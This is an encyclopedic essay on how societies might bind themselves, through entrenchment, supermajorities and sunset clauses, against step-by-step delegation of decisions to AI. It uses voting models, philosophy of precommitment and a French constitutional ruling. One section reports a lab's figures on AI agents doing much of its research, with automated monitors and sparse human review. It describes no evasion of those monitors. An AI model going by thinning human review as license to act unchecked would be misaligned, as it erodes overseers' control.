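# Collective precommitment to limits on AI delegation through entrenchment and sunset clauses

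## Why agreeing to each step is not agreeing to the result

Collective precommitment to limits on AI delegation means that a society binds itself in advance, usually by law, to limits on handing decisions from people to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It can do this with existing legal tools. Constitutions have long made some rules harder to repeal than ordinary laws, and legislatures have long given some powers an expiry date. The case for using these tools here is that a society can approve every transfer of decisions to AI systems without ever approving the arrangement that the transfers add up to.

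A hypothetical public office pays housing benefit, and at first its officers read and decide every claim. The office then buys an AI system that sorts claims into a fast queue and a slow one. Later, the system also recommends to officers whether to grant or refuse each claim. Eventually, it decides claims by itself, and the remaining officers handle appeals.

*Delegation to AI* means having an AI system make decisions that people used to make, whether or not a person still signs them. In the middle of this story, an officer who has four minutes per file and accepts nearly every recommendation still signs the decisions, but the system makes them. This is *nominal human control*, in which a person formally decides but in practice adopts the system's output. Even sorting claims counts as delegation, because a person used to decide which ones needed a careful reader.

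A *step* is one act of delegation that people decide on separately, and the office took three. The *end state* is the division of decisions between people and AI systems after the last step. Here, nobody on the staff has granted or refused a first claim for years and new recruits never learn how, a result the council did not vote on when it bought the sorting software.

A *limit on delegation* is a rule that reserves a function for people, requires human approval, or caps what an AI system may decide. In this office, such a rule might allow only officers to hear appeals, require an officer to approve every refusal, or let the system decide at most 30% of claims.

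### Three votes and a package

Suppose the people the office serves vote on each step. They fall into three equal groups: people with irregular earnings, people with long medical histories and people with missing papers. Each step speeds up payment for two groups, which is worth +1 to each, and harms the third, which counts as −3. Sorting sends people with irregular earnings to the slow queue. The system's recommendations are often wrong about people with long medical histories. Once the system decides alone, people with missing papers have no officer to explain themselves to.

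| Group | Sorting | Recommendation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Long medical histories | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Missing papers | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Vote | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | package fails 3–0 |

Each group votes for the steps that benefit it and against the one that harms it, so every step passes, yet every group ends at −1. A *package vote*, which is a single vote between all the steps and none of them, would fail unanimously.

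The voters would vote the same way even with perfect foresight. In the last vote, automatic decision is worth +1 to two groups whatever has happened earlier, so they pass it. Everyone can foresee this when voting on recommendation. Since that vote can't change the last one, they may as well judge recommendation by what it does for them, and it passes too. Sorting passes for the same reason.

The argument holds because the effects are additive, meaning that the value of a step to a group does not depend on which other steps are in place. If the steps interacted, a forecast of later steps could change an early vote. For example, automatic decision might do more damage in an office that had already lost its experienced readers, so a group might reject recommendation to prevent what comes after it. In the additive case, a forecast would not change any vote, so information alone does not fix the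 problem, which lies in the question the office puts to its voters.

After sorting, people with irregular earnings have a running total of −3 and the other two groups +1. After recommendation, people with irregular earnings and people with long medical histories are both at −2, while people with missing papers are at +2. The votes for the last step therefore come from the two groups that are already behind. They are trying to recover some of their losses, and each gains a point. People with missing papers, the only group that was ahead, drop to −1.

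A vote on the whole package would show everyone the loss, but the steps could still pass one at a time afterward. Suppose the voters reject the package and keep their officers. A week later someone proposes sorting alone, and it passes because two groups gain from it. Majority preferences in this example form a cycle: a majority prefers sorting to nothing, sorting and recommendation to sorting alone, all three steps to two, and nothing to all three. The groups could promise each other to vote every step down, which would leave each of them a point better off than if all three passed, but any two of them could gain by breaking the promise. This is the reason for interest in precommitment, which uses rules that still hold after the vote.

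If each of the three groups gains *g* from two steps and loses *l* from the other, each ends at 2*g* − *l*, so everyone ends up worse off only when the loss is more than twice the gain. Had the harm been 1.5, everyone would have ended at +0.5, and the three separate approvals would have been a good guide to the whole. The losing group must also change from step to step. If people with missing papers lost every time, they would end at −9 and the others at +3, and the package would pass 2–1. This is the familiar problem of a majority outvoting a minority, which a package vote does not solve.

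Another way out, in theory, is to have an official add up the gains and losses from each step. At every step in the table, the losers lose 3 and the winners gain a total of 2, so the official would reject each one without looking at the whole package. Majority voting cannot do this, because it counts each vote equally, however much the voter has at stake. But for the official's method to work, somebody would have to measure the harms and compare them across groups, and the groups would have strong reason to exaggerate theirs.

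### Steps too small to notice

One person can reach an end state that nobody wants, even without conflict between groups. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) gives the classic case, a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1000. In the retelling by *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a blog post, he cannot tell any setting from the next, but he can tell distant settings apart, and some are excruciating. He gets $10,000 for every increase, as The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009) reports, and he can never turn the dial back. At every setting he has a good reason to go up by one, since he earns money for a difference he cannot feel. If he keeps going to the last setting, he ends up with $10 million and in agony, and he would gladly give back the money to return to 0.

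Philosophers find this puzzling because each of his preferences makes sense, but together they do not fit the usual account of rational choice. That account requires preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that someone who prefers B to A and C to B should also prefer C to A. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) notes that the man may prefer setting 51 to setting 4, for the money, and setting 103 to setting 51, but this does not mean he prefers 103 to 4.

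Quinn thought this predicament was ordinary, and compared it to taking one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette or one more idle moment. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes the general form as an act whose bad effects are insubstantial each time but significant when it is repeated over time. Quinn's advice was to pick an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. This is hard because one more increase still looks like a good deal at that point, for the same reason all the earlier ones did.

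Chrisoula Andreou (2006), in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, applied the self-torturer puzzle to groups. Environmental damage often builds up from effects that are negligible one by one. Andreou argued that this can happen even without the conflict of interest usually used to explain it, in which each polluter gains while everyone else bears the harm. A unified collective can ruin itself by following informed and understandable preferences if those preferences are intransitive.

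The same thing can happen in the benefits office. Suppose that instead of holding three big votes, it raises the share of claims that the system decides alone by a tenth of a percentage point each week. Each increase brings a real saving, and no claimant or officer could tell an office at 41.3% from one at 41.4%. After a thousand weeks, a little over nineteen years, the system decides every claim alone. Everybody may have agreed to each increase and still prefer the office they started with.

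One objection to the puzzle denies that adjacent settings feel the same. If setting 1000 hurts and setting 0 does not, the pain must come in somewhere, and a man who rated his pain many times at settings 400 and 401 might find a small average difference. Some increase would then hurt him more than $10,000 could make up for, and he should stop before it. A similar doubt applies to the moral puzzles about very small harms to each of a large number of people, which *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) discusses together with Quinn's argument. This is fairly good news for an office, which can measure its error rate. Nobody can see a week's change, but a comparison with five years ago might show a serious decline. Seeing the drift does not stop it, though, since Quinn's man can compare the settings every week and knows where the dial leads, yet keeps turning it up.

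The voting example and the self-torturer end similarly for different reasons. The three groups have conflicting interests. Each group's preferences are consistent, and each step does serious, visible harm to someone, who votes against it. The circle appears only in the majority votes. The self-torturer's circle is in his own preferences, because he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. His case also can't be written as a table of gains and losses like the one above, because if every increase were worth something to him and the values simply added up, a thousand increases would be worth something too.

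This affects which remedy fits. Where groups conflict, the losers of each vote protest, and a decision-maker who reads the minutes of all the votes together can see what they are adding up to. Where an office raises the system's share of decisions by a tenth of a percentage point at a time, there are no protests to read. An all-or-nothing vote also suits that office badly, because the best share is probably neither 0 nor 100%. A cap suits it better, but any cap will look arbitrary up close, because the office can argue every week that if 30% is acceptable, so is 30.1%.

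### How fast steps can accumulate

Real delegation can take much less than nineteen years. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published figures about its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February, an average gain of about one percentage point a week.

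Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4, where a person gives a general instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the task. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, but Anthropic does not claim that any of it is at AL5.

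It is harder to say how much supervision that involves. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many actions, were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before execution, and it blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags some 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person, by Mint's account. Staff may well check the agents' work in other ways, but machines now do much of the monitoring as well as the work.

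All of this is self-reported. Anthropic built the index from its own records, including workplace messages on Slack. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That estimate of speed does not confirm the 26% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

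The upward trend is easier to believe than the exact number. Even if the true share were half of what Anthropic reports, someone reviewing the company's arrangements once a year could have found that it was almost zero at one review and an eighth of the work at the next.

Lawmakers have four devices for deciding on an end state while they can still choose it, though whether a yes then amounts to consent is a harder question. Precommitment means removing an option, or making it harder to take, because one judges it bad now but expects to want it later. For example, voters who have rejected the package might also bar sorting from being reintroduced on its own. Entrenchment makes a rule, such as the 30% cap, harder to repeal than an ordinary law. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the office's authority to automate would lapse if nobody acted.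 Mandatory reauthorization requires the office to get new approval at intervals to lawfully continue an automated function.

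## Precommitment and the question of who binds whom

The voters who turned down the package may want to prevent anyone from bringing sorting back the following week. Individuals often have a similar wish, and the theory of precommitment began with them. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked whether someone who picks the best plan today will still follow it later if everything turns out as expected. He concluded that they generally will not, because people give distant events less weight than near ones, and so the weights change as the events get nearer.

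Suppose the manager of the benefits office gives a weight of 1 to what happens this year, 0.6 to what happens a year from now, 0.5 at two years and 0.45 at three. Letting the system decide claims alone two years from now would save the office 10 in that year and cost it 15 the year after, when no one on staff can handle a difficult case any more. Today the saving is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 to her and the loss 15 × 0.45 = 6.75, so she decides against it. Two years later, having learned nothing new, she values the saving at the full 10 and the loss at 15 × 0.6 = 9, so she goes ahead.

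Strotz proved that a planner is safe from such reversals only if the weight shrinks by the same factor every year, so that an event *t* years away has weight *kᵗ* for some constant *k*. A manager with *k* = 0.9 would reject the change both today, when the weighted values are 8.1 and 10.9, and in two years, when they are 10 and 13.5.

According to Strotz, someone who knows that she reverses herself has two options. She can give up her ideal plan for the best one she would actually follow, which he called consistent planning. Or she can precommit, by ruling out the option she would later switch to or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz's examples include savings clubs with poor returns and his own academic salary, which he chose to receive over twelve months instead of nine although he could have used the interest. He expected people to regret their precommitments at some point, since a commitment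 is unnecessary if nobody ever wants to escape it.

The political theorist Jon Elster set out stricter conditions in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, people bind themselves by acting now to make a certain later decision more likely. The act must start some process in the outside world, and it must be easier to carry out than holding firm would be later. Verbeek (2007) restates Elster's idea as leaving a person with only some of the options she would otherwise have had later. Strotz's version is looser because it penalizes an option without removing it. It suits law better, since a legislature can seldom remove a choice from its successors completely.

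A plan leaves a person's options unchanged. If the manager writes "no automation before 2030" in her diary, she can cross it out, which is why Elster did not count such decisions to decide as precommitment. A promise gives another person a right, which that person can waive. If the manager promises her officers that she will keep them and they later prefer a redundancy payment, they can release her from the promise, and it no longer protects the claimants. Strotz nevertheless counted promises as a mild form of precommitment, presumably because breaking one has bad consequences for the person who made it.

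People can also bind themselves in order to threaten others. Thomas Schelling, who also wrote about commitment in 1956, was interested in its use in bargaining. A general may burn the bridges behind his own army to convince the enemy that he will fight, even if he feels no temptation to retreat. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) distinguishes this strategic precommitment from the nonstrategic kind, traditionally understood as a calm decision made to prevent later impassioned ones. A country might limit delegation to AI for either reason, to show rivals that it will hold back if they do or because it distrusts its own later choices.

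### What Ulysses had

Writers on self-binding usually start with the *Odyssey*. The Sirens' song draws sailors to their deaths, and Ulysses wants to hear it. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he begs, they keep rowing, and he survives.

Ulysses's plan worked for three reasons. He foresaw the temptation, because Circe had warned him about the song and its effect. He gave his orders while he was clear-headed, before anyone could hear the song. And his crew had good reason to keep him tied up even when he ordered them to release him, because they could not hear the song and would have died with him on the rocks.

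Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since the captain who wants to be free is the same man who asked for the ropes. Elster (2000), in a book also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, opens the part on constitutions with a seventeenth-century answer from Spinoza. Spinoza regarded a kingdom's fundamental laws as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers obey him by refusing any command that breaks them. Spinoza added that Ulysses thanked his comrades afterwards.

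Spinoza's comparison works fairly well for a king, who gives both orders and can say later which one he meant. It is harder to apply to the benefits office. If one majority votes for a limit and a different majority later votes to lift it, an official who refuses the second order can't claim to be obeying the majority that gave it.

### Patients who authorize their own treatment

Some people with severe mental illness bind themselves roughly as Ulysses did. While they are well, they use a *self-binding directive* to instruct clinicians to treat them during a later episode, even if they refuse treatment at the time. Mental health laws in some parts of Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for such directives.

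*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) examines patients' views of such directives. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent an online survey to its mailing list, and 932 people with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. One question was whether clinicians should respect a person's advance care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Of the respondents, 719 (77%) thought this was a good idea, 90 (10%) did not, and 120 (13%) took neither side.

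The researchers then analysed the written reasons of 565 respondents. Among the 463 who favoured the directives, 411 (89%) wrote that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite switch, after which they become almost a different person. Of the 65 who rejected the idea, 33 had practical worries, such as that a directive might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Twenty-six objected that their thinking during an episode is valid too. One of them wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human".

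These figures probably overstate support among patients in general. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people think the idea is good. Favouring a directive is also easier than writing one. In the first report on the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, 88% wanted to plan their care before losing the capacity to decide, but 64% had not done so. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, cites two surveys in which about 11% and 17% had made a formal advance statement requesting treatment.

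Still, most of the people who gave reasons had been hospitalized for their illness, and a third had been detained. They had been through episodes and recovered, so they could compare the two states. A society deciding how much to delegate to AI systems has no earlier episode to look back on. The first report also found more interest in self-binding among people who trusted mental health services, as one would expect if the choice depends on who will enforce the commitment as well as on its terms.

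### Whether a people can bind itself

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how government by consent can be squared with a constitutional convention that forecloses later consent. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, reconstructs the core of Holmes's answer, which has three parts:

1. A collection of individuals cannot act as one body until they settle on a procedure for making decisions.
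2. They cannot decide anything of substance if the procedure itself is always open to challenge.
3. Anyone who wants later generations to be able to govern themselves must therefore make the procedure hard to change.

On this view, a constitution gives people a power they would otherwise lack. Holmes compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which make speech possible.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, replied that Holmes's argument supports something other than precommitment. A community that fixes a procedure accepts whatever comes out of it, whereas Ulysses ruled out one particular act. A law that requires a package vote before any automation would fix a procedure. Holmes's argument would give much less support to a law that lets only officers hear appeals, because that law would rule out a result.

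The analogy with Ulysses supports the second kind of law only if the community is sane when it adopts the rule and deranged when it wants to repeal it. Waldron doubted that politics works this way. Communities do panic, but a compulsory delay before the final vote would let the panic pass while leaving the majority in charge. Most political disagreements last much longer, and the people on each side are thinking clearly and acting in good faith. If most voters favoured a limit in 2027 and most oppose it in 2040, there is no obvious reason to treat the 2027 majority as the community's true self.

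Waldron also doubted that judges are like Ulysses's crew, because the crew had exact instructions, while judges apply abstract principles and must use their own judgment. He compared judges to a friend who takes a drinker's car keys for the evening. If the drinker's child falls ill at midnight, the friend has to decide what to do, and the drinker is no longer governing himself through the friend. A limit on AI delegation would soon raise the same problem. If the law requires "human approval" of every refusal of benefit, a court will have to decide whether an officer who has four minutes per file can meet that requirement.

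Kis accepts that a democracy differs from Ulysses in both respects but rejects Waldron's conclusion. Waldron regards an elected legislature as a form of self-government, yet most citizens may disagree with what their representatives decide, and representatives use their own judgment. The objections to constitutional courts would therefore apply to parliaments too. Kis proposes dropping weakness of will from the model. People who are rational throughout can still have reason to bind themselves to a procedure that is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions.

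The benefits office fits Kis's version better than it fits the *Odyssey*. None of the three groups panics or acts against its own judgment. Every group does better under a package vote than under separate votes, so each has reason to bind itself to the package. Kis was writing about public-spirited citizens and these groups vote for their own interests, but the argument has the same form. But it depends on the groups agreeing about the result. If one group were better off in the end state, binding everyone would mean overruling that group, and Waldron's objection would apply again.

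Elster came to doubt the collective version of precommitment. In 1979 he had suggested that voters use periodic elections to bind themselves against their impulsiveness, but he later called this a mistake. In *Ulysses Unbound* he argued that a person has a part that makes long-term plans and can restrain the others, but that no group in society has a built-in claim to speak for the general interest. He wrote that society has "neither an ego nor an id". Constitution makers mostly restrain other people, such as future majorities. The book's preface credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the blunter view that people in politics only ever try to bind others.

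Seip's remark goes too far, because governments sometimes bind themselves when they gain by it. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, gives the example of rulers who can borrow at lower interest because they credibly commit to repaying their debts. But Elster's point gives a good way to check any proposed limit on AI, which is to ask who bears the burden. If benefits officers campaign for a ban on automation and claimants wait three months longer for their money as a result, the officers are binding the claimants, even if they describe the ban as society binding itself.

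### The dead and the living

Even a generation that binds itself will pass its rules on to people who had no say in them. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, writing that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and take its produce without damaging it. Jefferson allowed a generation to bind itself but not its successors. Using mortality tables, he calculated that a generation stays in the majority for about nineteen years, and he concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. He did not think the power to repeal a law was an adequate substitute, because many obstacles can keep a majority from using it.

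Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living who benefit from the improvements may fairly owe something in return. He warned that if all laws ended on a fixed date, property would become insecure and factions would fight over which laws should come next. He also thought that people who leave a law in place without objecting tacitly assent to it.

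More recently, Chatziathanasiou's *Constitutions as Chains?* has recommended constitutional limits that are not overly restrictive, and left the best design as an empirical question. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't much help with a change that is itself hard to undo. The benefits office that automates by a tenth of a percentage point a week would be fully automated in about one of Jefferson's generations. The next generation would then inherit an office in which nobody knows how to decide a claim. The absence of a limit binds them too, arguably more tightly than a limit would have, because they could repeal a law in an afternoon but would need years to train officers. Jefferson's principle of usufruct seems to favour some limit here, because it allows the living to use the office but not to ruin it.

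Madison's idea of tacit assent is less helpful, because if silence counts as agreement to an old constitution, it would also seem to count as agreement to many small increases in automation, including those nobody noticed.

### Temptation or better judgment

Suppose the council caps the system at 30% of claims and three years later wants to raise the cap to 60%. On the Ulysses model, this is a temptation the cap was meant to guard against, but the council may simply know more than it did when it set the cap.

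George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, reports that in behavioural economics a person is impulsive when she temporarily prefers an option that is poorer by her usual standards, without any new information about its value. The manager's reversal at the start of this section was impulsive in this sense, because the only change was that the saving had come closer. If audits had meanwhile shown that the system wrongly refused fewer people than the officers did, changing her mind would have been a reasonable response to evidence.

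With AI, a motive to loosen a limit and new information that might justify loosening it usually come together. Systems improve quickly, so a council that is short of money can nearly always point to some improvement since the last vote, and it will be inclined to find that persuasive. Strotz thought that people don't precommit more often mainly because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and that they will even pay to keep their options open. A fixed cap on a fast-changing technology has serious consequences if it turns out to be wrong.

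A council could reduce that drawback by writing down in advance what would change its mind. It might agree to raise the cap once the system's rate of wrongful refusals has stayed below the officers' rate for two years, as measured by someone other than the vendor. If the council then wants to raise the cap without that evidence, it will at least have to explain what else has changed. The council could also require that any increase in automation take effect two years after the vote, so that nobody votes for it to close this spring's budget gap. Strotz suggests in closing that people judge the future fairly well as long as it does not include the next year or two. Waldron's preference for delay over a permanent bar also supports this delay.

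Evidence helps only while somebody can assess it, and delegation can leave nobody able to. Delegation can also change what people care about. Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and, as a socialist, plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as someone else, but in middle age he does ask her to revoke it.

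The older man's change of mind doesn't fit Ainslie's definition, because his new preference isn't temporary. His values have changed for good, and he may have learned nothing that bears on the peasants' claim to the land. His wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that only the young man could release her from it. Strotz had met the same difficulty in economics. He asked at which date a person should be sovereign if they set up an irrevocable trust and later want it back. He found no general answer, and described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals".

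A town that has lived with an automated office for twenty years may sincerely prefer it, but that would not prove the change was good. Elster made a similar remark about education, that almost any upbringing can produce adults who approve of it. But people who grew up with human officers also learned to prefer what they had. The nobleman's case therefore gives a reason to distrust both generations as judges of each other. It gives a reason to prefer the earlier generation's choice only where that choice can still be reversed and the later generation's cannot.

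### A ban that everyone wants and nobody keeps

One writer on an internet forum has called for a "Ulysses Pact" on AI. The Sirens' song stands for the breakthroughs and riches that AI may bring, and the rocks for the risk that it destroys humanity. The writer hopes for systems that let people enjoy the song without steering toward the rocks, and for limits chosen while people can still choose them.

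Circe told Ulysses where the danger lay and what to do about it. The proposal describes the temptation to delegate to AI less precisely, and people who work on AI disagree about where the dangers lie, with some doubting that there are any. Ulysses was also bound before he heard the Sirens, whereas the chance to set limits before delegation begins has partly passed. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research by August 2026. Enforcement is the weakest part of the analogy. Ulysses' crew had their ears blocked, but the voters, officials and companies who would have to enforce limits on AI are as tempted as anyone, and they have rivals pursuing the same gains. The proposal raises the question of how to design such limits but does not answer it.

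A reader of the post asked what would happen if Ulysses, once untied, ordered the ship to turn around or found a new crew of ignorant sailors to take him back. Another reader answered with a children's story in which Frog puts cookies in a box so that he and Toad will stop eating them, and Toad points out that they can open the box.

The three groups in the benefits office have Toad's problem. Before the first vote, someone proposes banning all three steps, and the ban passes unanimously for the same reason the package failed. Any group can then propose lifting all or part of the ban, which takes only a simple majority.

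| Motion | Irregular earnings | Long medical histories | Missing papers | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all three steps | for | for | for | passes 3–0 |
| Lift the whole ban at once | against | against | against | fails 3–0 |
| Lift it for sorting | against (−3) | for (+1) | for (+1) | passes 2–1 |
| Lift it for recommendation | for (+1) | against (−3) | for (+1) | passes 2–1 |
| Lift it for decision | for (+1) | for (+1) | against (−3) | passes 2–1 |

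Nobody can lift the whole ban at once, but three exceptions together remove it completely. Each group votes against one exception and for the other two. People with irregular earnings, for example, oppose the first exception, lose, and then help pass the others.

No group's preferences change at any point. People with missing papers like sorting just as much when they vote to ban it as when they vote to allow it, and they learn nothing in between. Their vote changes only because the question changes from the whole package to a single step. They are not tempted in Ainslie's sense, and they have not become different people like the nobleman. Waldron is right that this community has no weak-willed self to restrain, but it still has a reason to bind itself, which every group shares.

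The groups could try to protect the ban by adding a rule that it can be lifted only as a whole, since a motion to do that always fails. This is Holmes's kind of rule, which fixes the question and leaves the answer to the voters. But if a simple majority can change the added rule too, the two groups that want sorting will first vote to allow exceptions and then vote for theirs. Further rules of this kind would fail in the same way. Each exception has the support of exactly two thirds of the voters, so the ban will last only if lifting it, or changing the rule that protects it, requires more than two thirds.

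## Entrenchment of limits on delegation

The three groups in the benefits office need a rule that two of them cannot repeal. Repealing such an *entrenched* rule may take a larger majority, a popular vote or the consent of some other body. Constitution makers have mostly used entrenchment to protect elections, minorities and the form of government, but they could also use it to protect a limit on AI delegation.

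### Forms of entrenchment

The main forms run roughly from weak to strong:

| Form | What it takes to change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | A simple majority of the legislature | A law capping automated decisions at 30% |
| Supermajority | A larger share of the legislature | New Zealand's voting age (three quarters of all members, or else a referendum) |
| Referendum | The consent of the voters | Australia's constitution (a majority nationally and in most states) |
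| Unamendable clause | No amendment is lawful | Germany's guarantee of human dignity |
| Treaty | The consent of other states, or withdrawal | European Union rules on personal data |

The last two rows could change places. A state can often withdraw from a treaty, which may require only a government decision. An unamendable clause offers no formal exit, but Germany's constitution provides for its own replacement, and a new constitution could omit the clause.

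To entrench a rule securely, the special requirement for changing it must also apply to changing the requirement itself. In New Zealand, section 268 of the Electoral Act contains the three-quarters requirement but is not covered by it. A government could repeal that section by a simple majority and then change the voting age by another. Two groups in the benefits office could undo their ban in the same way. Canada's constitution closes this gap by requiring every province to agree to changes to the monarchy, the composition of the Supreme Court, or the section that sets this requirement.

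### What a threshold can stop

Suppose the ban on automation now covers itself, and lifting any part of it takes two thirds of the votes. Each of the three steps still passes with exactly two thirds. With three equal groups, any higher threshold would amount to requiring unanimity, which would stop all three steps but also some good ones.

For example, the office might let the system collect pay records from employers and certificates from clinics, so that claimants no longer have to. People with irregular earnings gain 3, and so do people with long medical histories. People with missing papers have no records for the system to collect, and they lose 1 because the office shortens the hours of the desk that helps with forms.

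| Proposal | Irregular earnings | Long medical histories | Missing papers | Sum | Two thirds | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | passes | fails |
| Recommendation | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | passes | fails |
| Decision | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | passes | fails |
| Record collection | +3 | +3 | −1 | +5 | passes | fails |

All four proposals win by two groups to one, so no threshold can separate the good one from the rest.

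More groups make the problem worse. If there are *n* equal groups and each step harms a different one, every step has the support of (*n* − 1)/*n* of the voters. With ten groups that is 90%, yet everyone is worse off after all ten steps if the harm is more than nine times the gain. A two-thirds rule stops a step that hurts more than a third of the voters, but not a series of steps that hurt small groups in turn, which is the danger here.

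Unanimity works better if the winners can pay the losers. People with irregular earnings and people with long medical histories gain 6 between them from record collection. If each group pays 0.6 to people with missing papers, those people end at +0.2 and everyone votes yes. Sorting still fails, because its winners gain only 2 and can't make up for a loss of 3. With payments, unanimity passes proposals whose gains exceed their losses, and no official has to measure anyone's harm. But money may be a poor substitute for an officer who listens, and a group with a veto can hold out for nearly all of the 6.

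A rule that the ban can only be lifted as a whole can also fail if other measures may be attached to the motion. All three groups lose from lifting the ban alone, but if someone adds record collection, the totals become +2, +2 and −2, and the motion passes by two groups to one. Those two groups would accept an automated office to get their records collected, although they could have had record collection without it. An entrenched package rule therefore has to limit what people may put in the package.

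### Whether a legislature may bind its successors

A council or parliament might try to entrench a limit in one of its own statutes. In countries that follow the British principle of parliamentary sovereignty, this generally fails, because a parliament that can make any law can also repeal any law. Australia's Flags Act of 1953 contains a clause meant to protect the national flag from later parliaments, but a later parliament could repeal the clause.

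The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002) that the traditional rule against entrenched statutes has no good justification. Legislatures already shape what their successors can do when they create agencies or delegate powers, and Posner and Vermeule thought that entrenching a statute was no more objectionable, as long as it broke no other constitutional rule. John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003). They defended the principle that a current legislature can repeal what an earlier one enacted, and objected that entrenching statutes would bypass the amendment procedure the American constitution provides for lasting rules.

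A council that dismisses its officers leaves its successor free to hire new ones, though doing so will be slow and expensive. If the council instead entrenches the 30% cap, its successor may vote nine to two to lift the cap, but the vote will have no effect. Roberts and Chemerinsky have a point that these differ in kind. Still, Posner and Vermeule's comparison is stronger for automation than for most policies, because the freedom to hire officers is of little use when nobody is left who can train them.

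Australian states are a partial exception to parliamentary sovereignty. A state parliament must follow any special procedure that state law sets for laws about the parliament's own constitution, powers or procedure. A cap on automated benefit decisions isn't such a law, so a later simple majority could lift it. A society that wants its limit to outlast the majority behind it will usually have to put it in a constitution or in law made above the national level.

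### The French ruling on self-revising algorithms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, contains such a limit. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorizes with suitable safeguards.

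France's parliament can't repeal an EU regulation such as the GDPR. France's constitutional court also treats compliance with EU regulations as a requirement of the French constitution, unless a regulation conflicts with a principle inherent in France's constitutional identity. But the EU's own institutions can amend the GDPR through their normal legislative procedure.

France also had a national statute that barred decisions based on automated processing alone. In 2018 parliament needed only an ordinary law to widen the exceptions so that public authorities could make individual decisions by algorithm. A group of senators challenged the law, and the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) settled the case.

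The senators argued that an authority that decides by algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual situations. They were particularly worried about self-learning algorithms. If a system can revise its own rules, they said, the authority can't know which rules the system applied to a given person, and has in effect handed over its own rule-making power.

The court struck down a few words elsewhere in the law but upheld the provision on algorithms. It reasoned that the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria that the authority had set in advance, and that three conditions protected the people affected:

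1. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If the authority can't disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it can't rely on the algorithm alone.
2. The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which must then decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm. A court can also review the decision.
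3. The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The court then held that an authority must keep enough mastery of its algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain in detail to each person how the algorithm handled their case. A self-learning algorithm, which can revise its own rules, therefore can't be the sole basis of a decision "without the control and validation" of the authority responsible for it.

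This limit is less firmly entrenched than it may seem, because the court drew its conclusion about self-revising algorithms from a duty of mastery in the statute. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, had proposed almost the same wording to keep authorities from using algorithms they no longer master and can't explain, such as deep learning. The court then judged the law's safeguards adequate when taken together. If parliament removed the duty, the court would have to decide whether the remaining safeguards were enough, and the 2018 ruling does not settle that question. The ruling has remained part of the court's case law, and a file that the Conseil constitutionnel (2023) compiled for a later case lists it among the decisions on algorithms.

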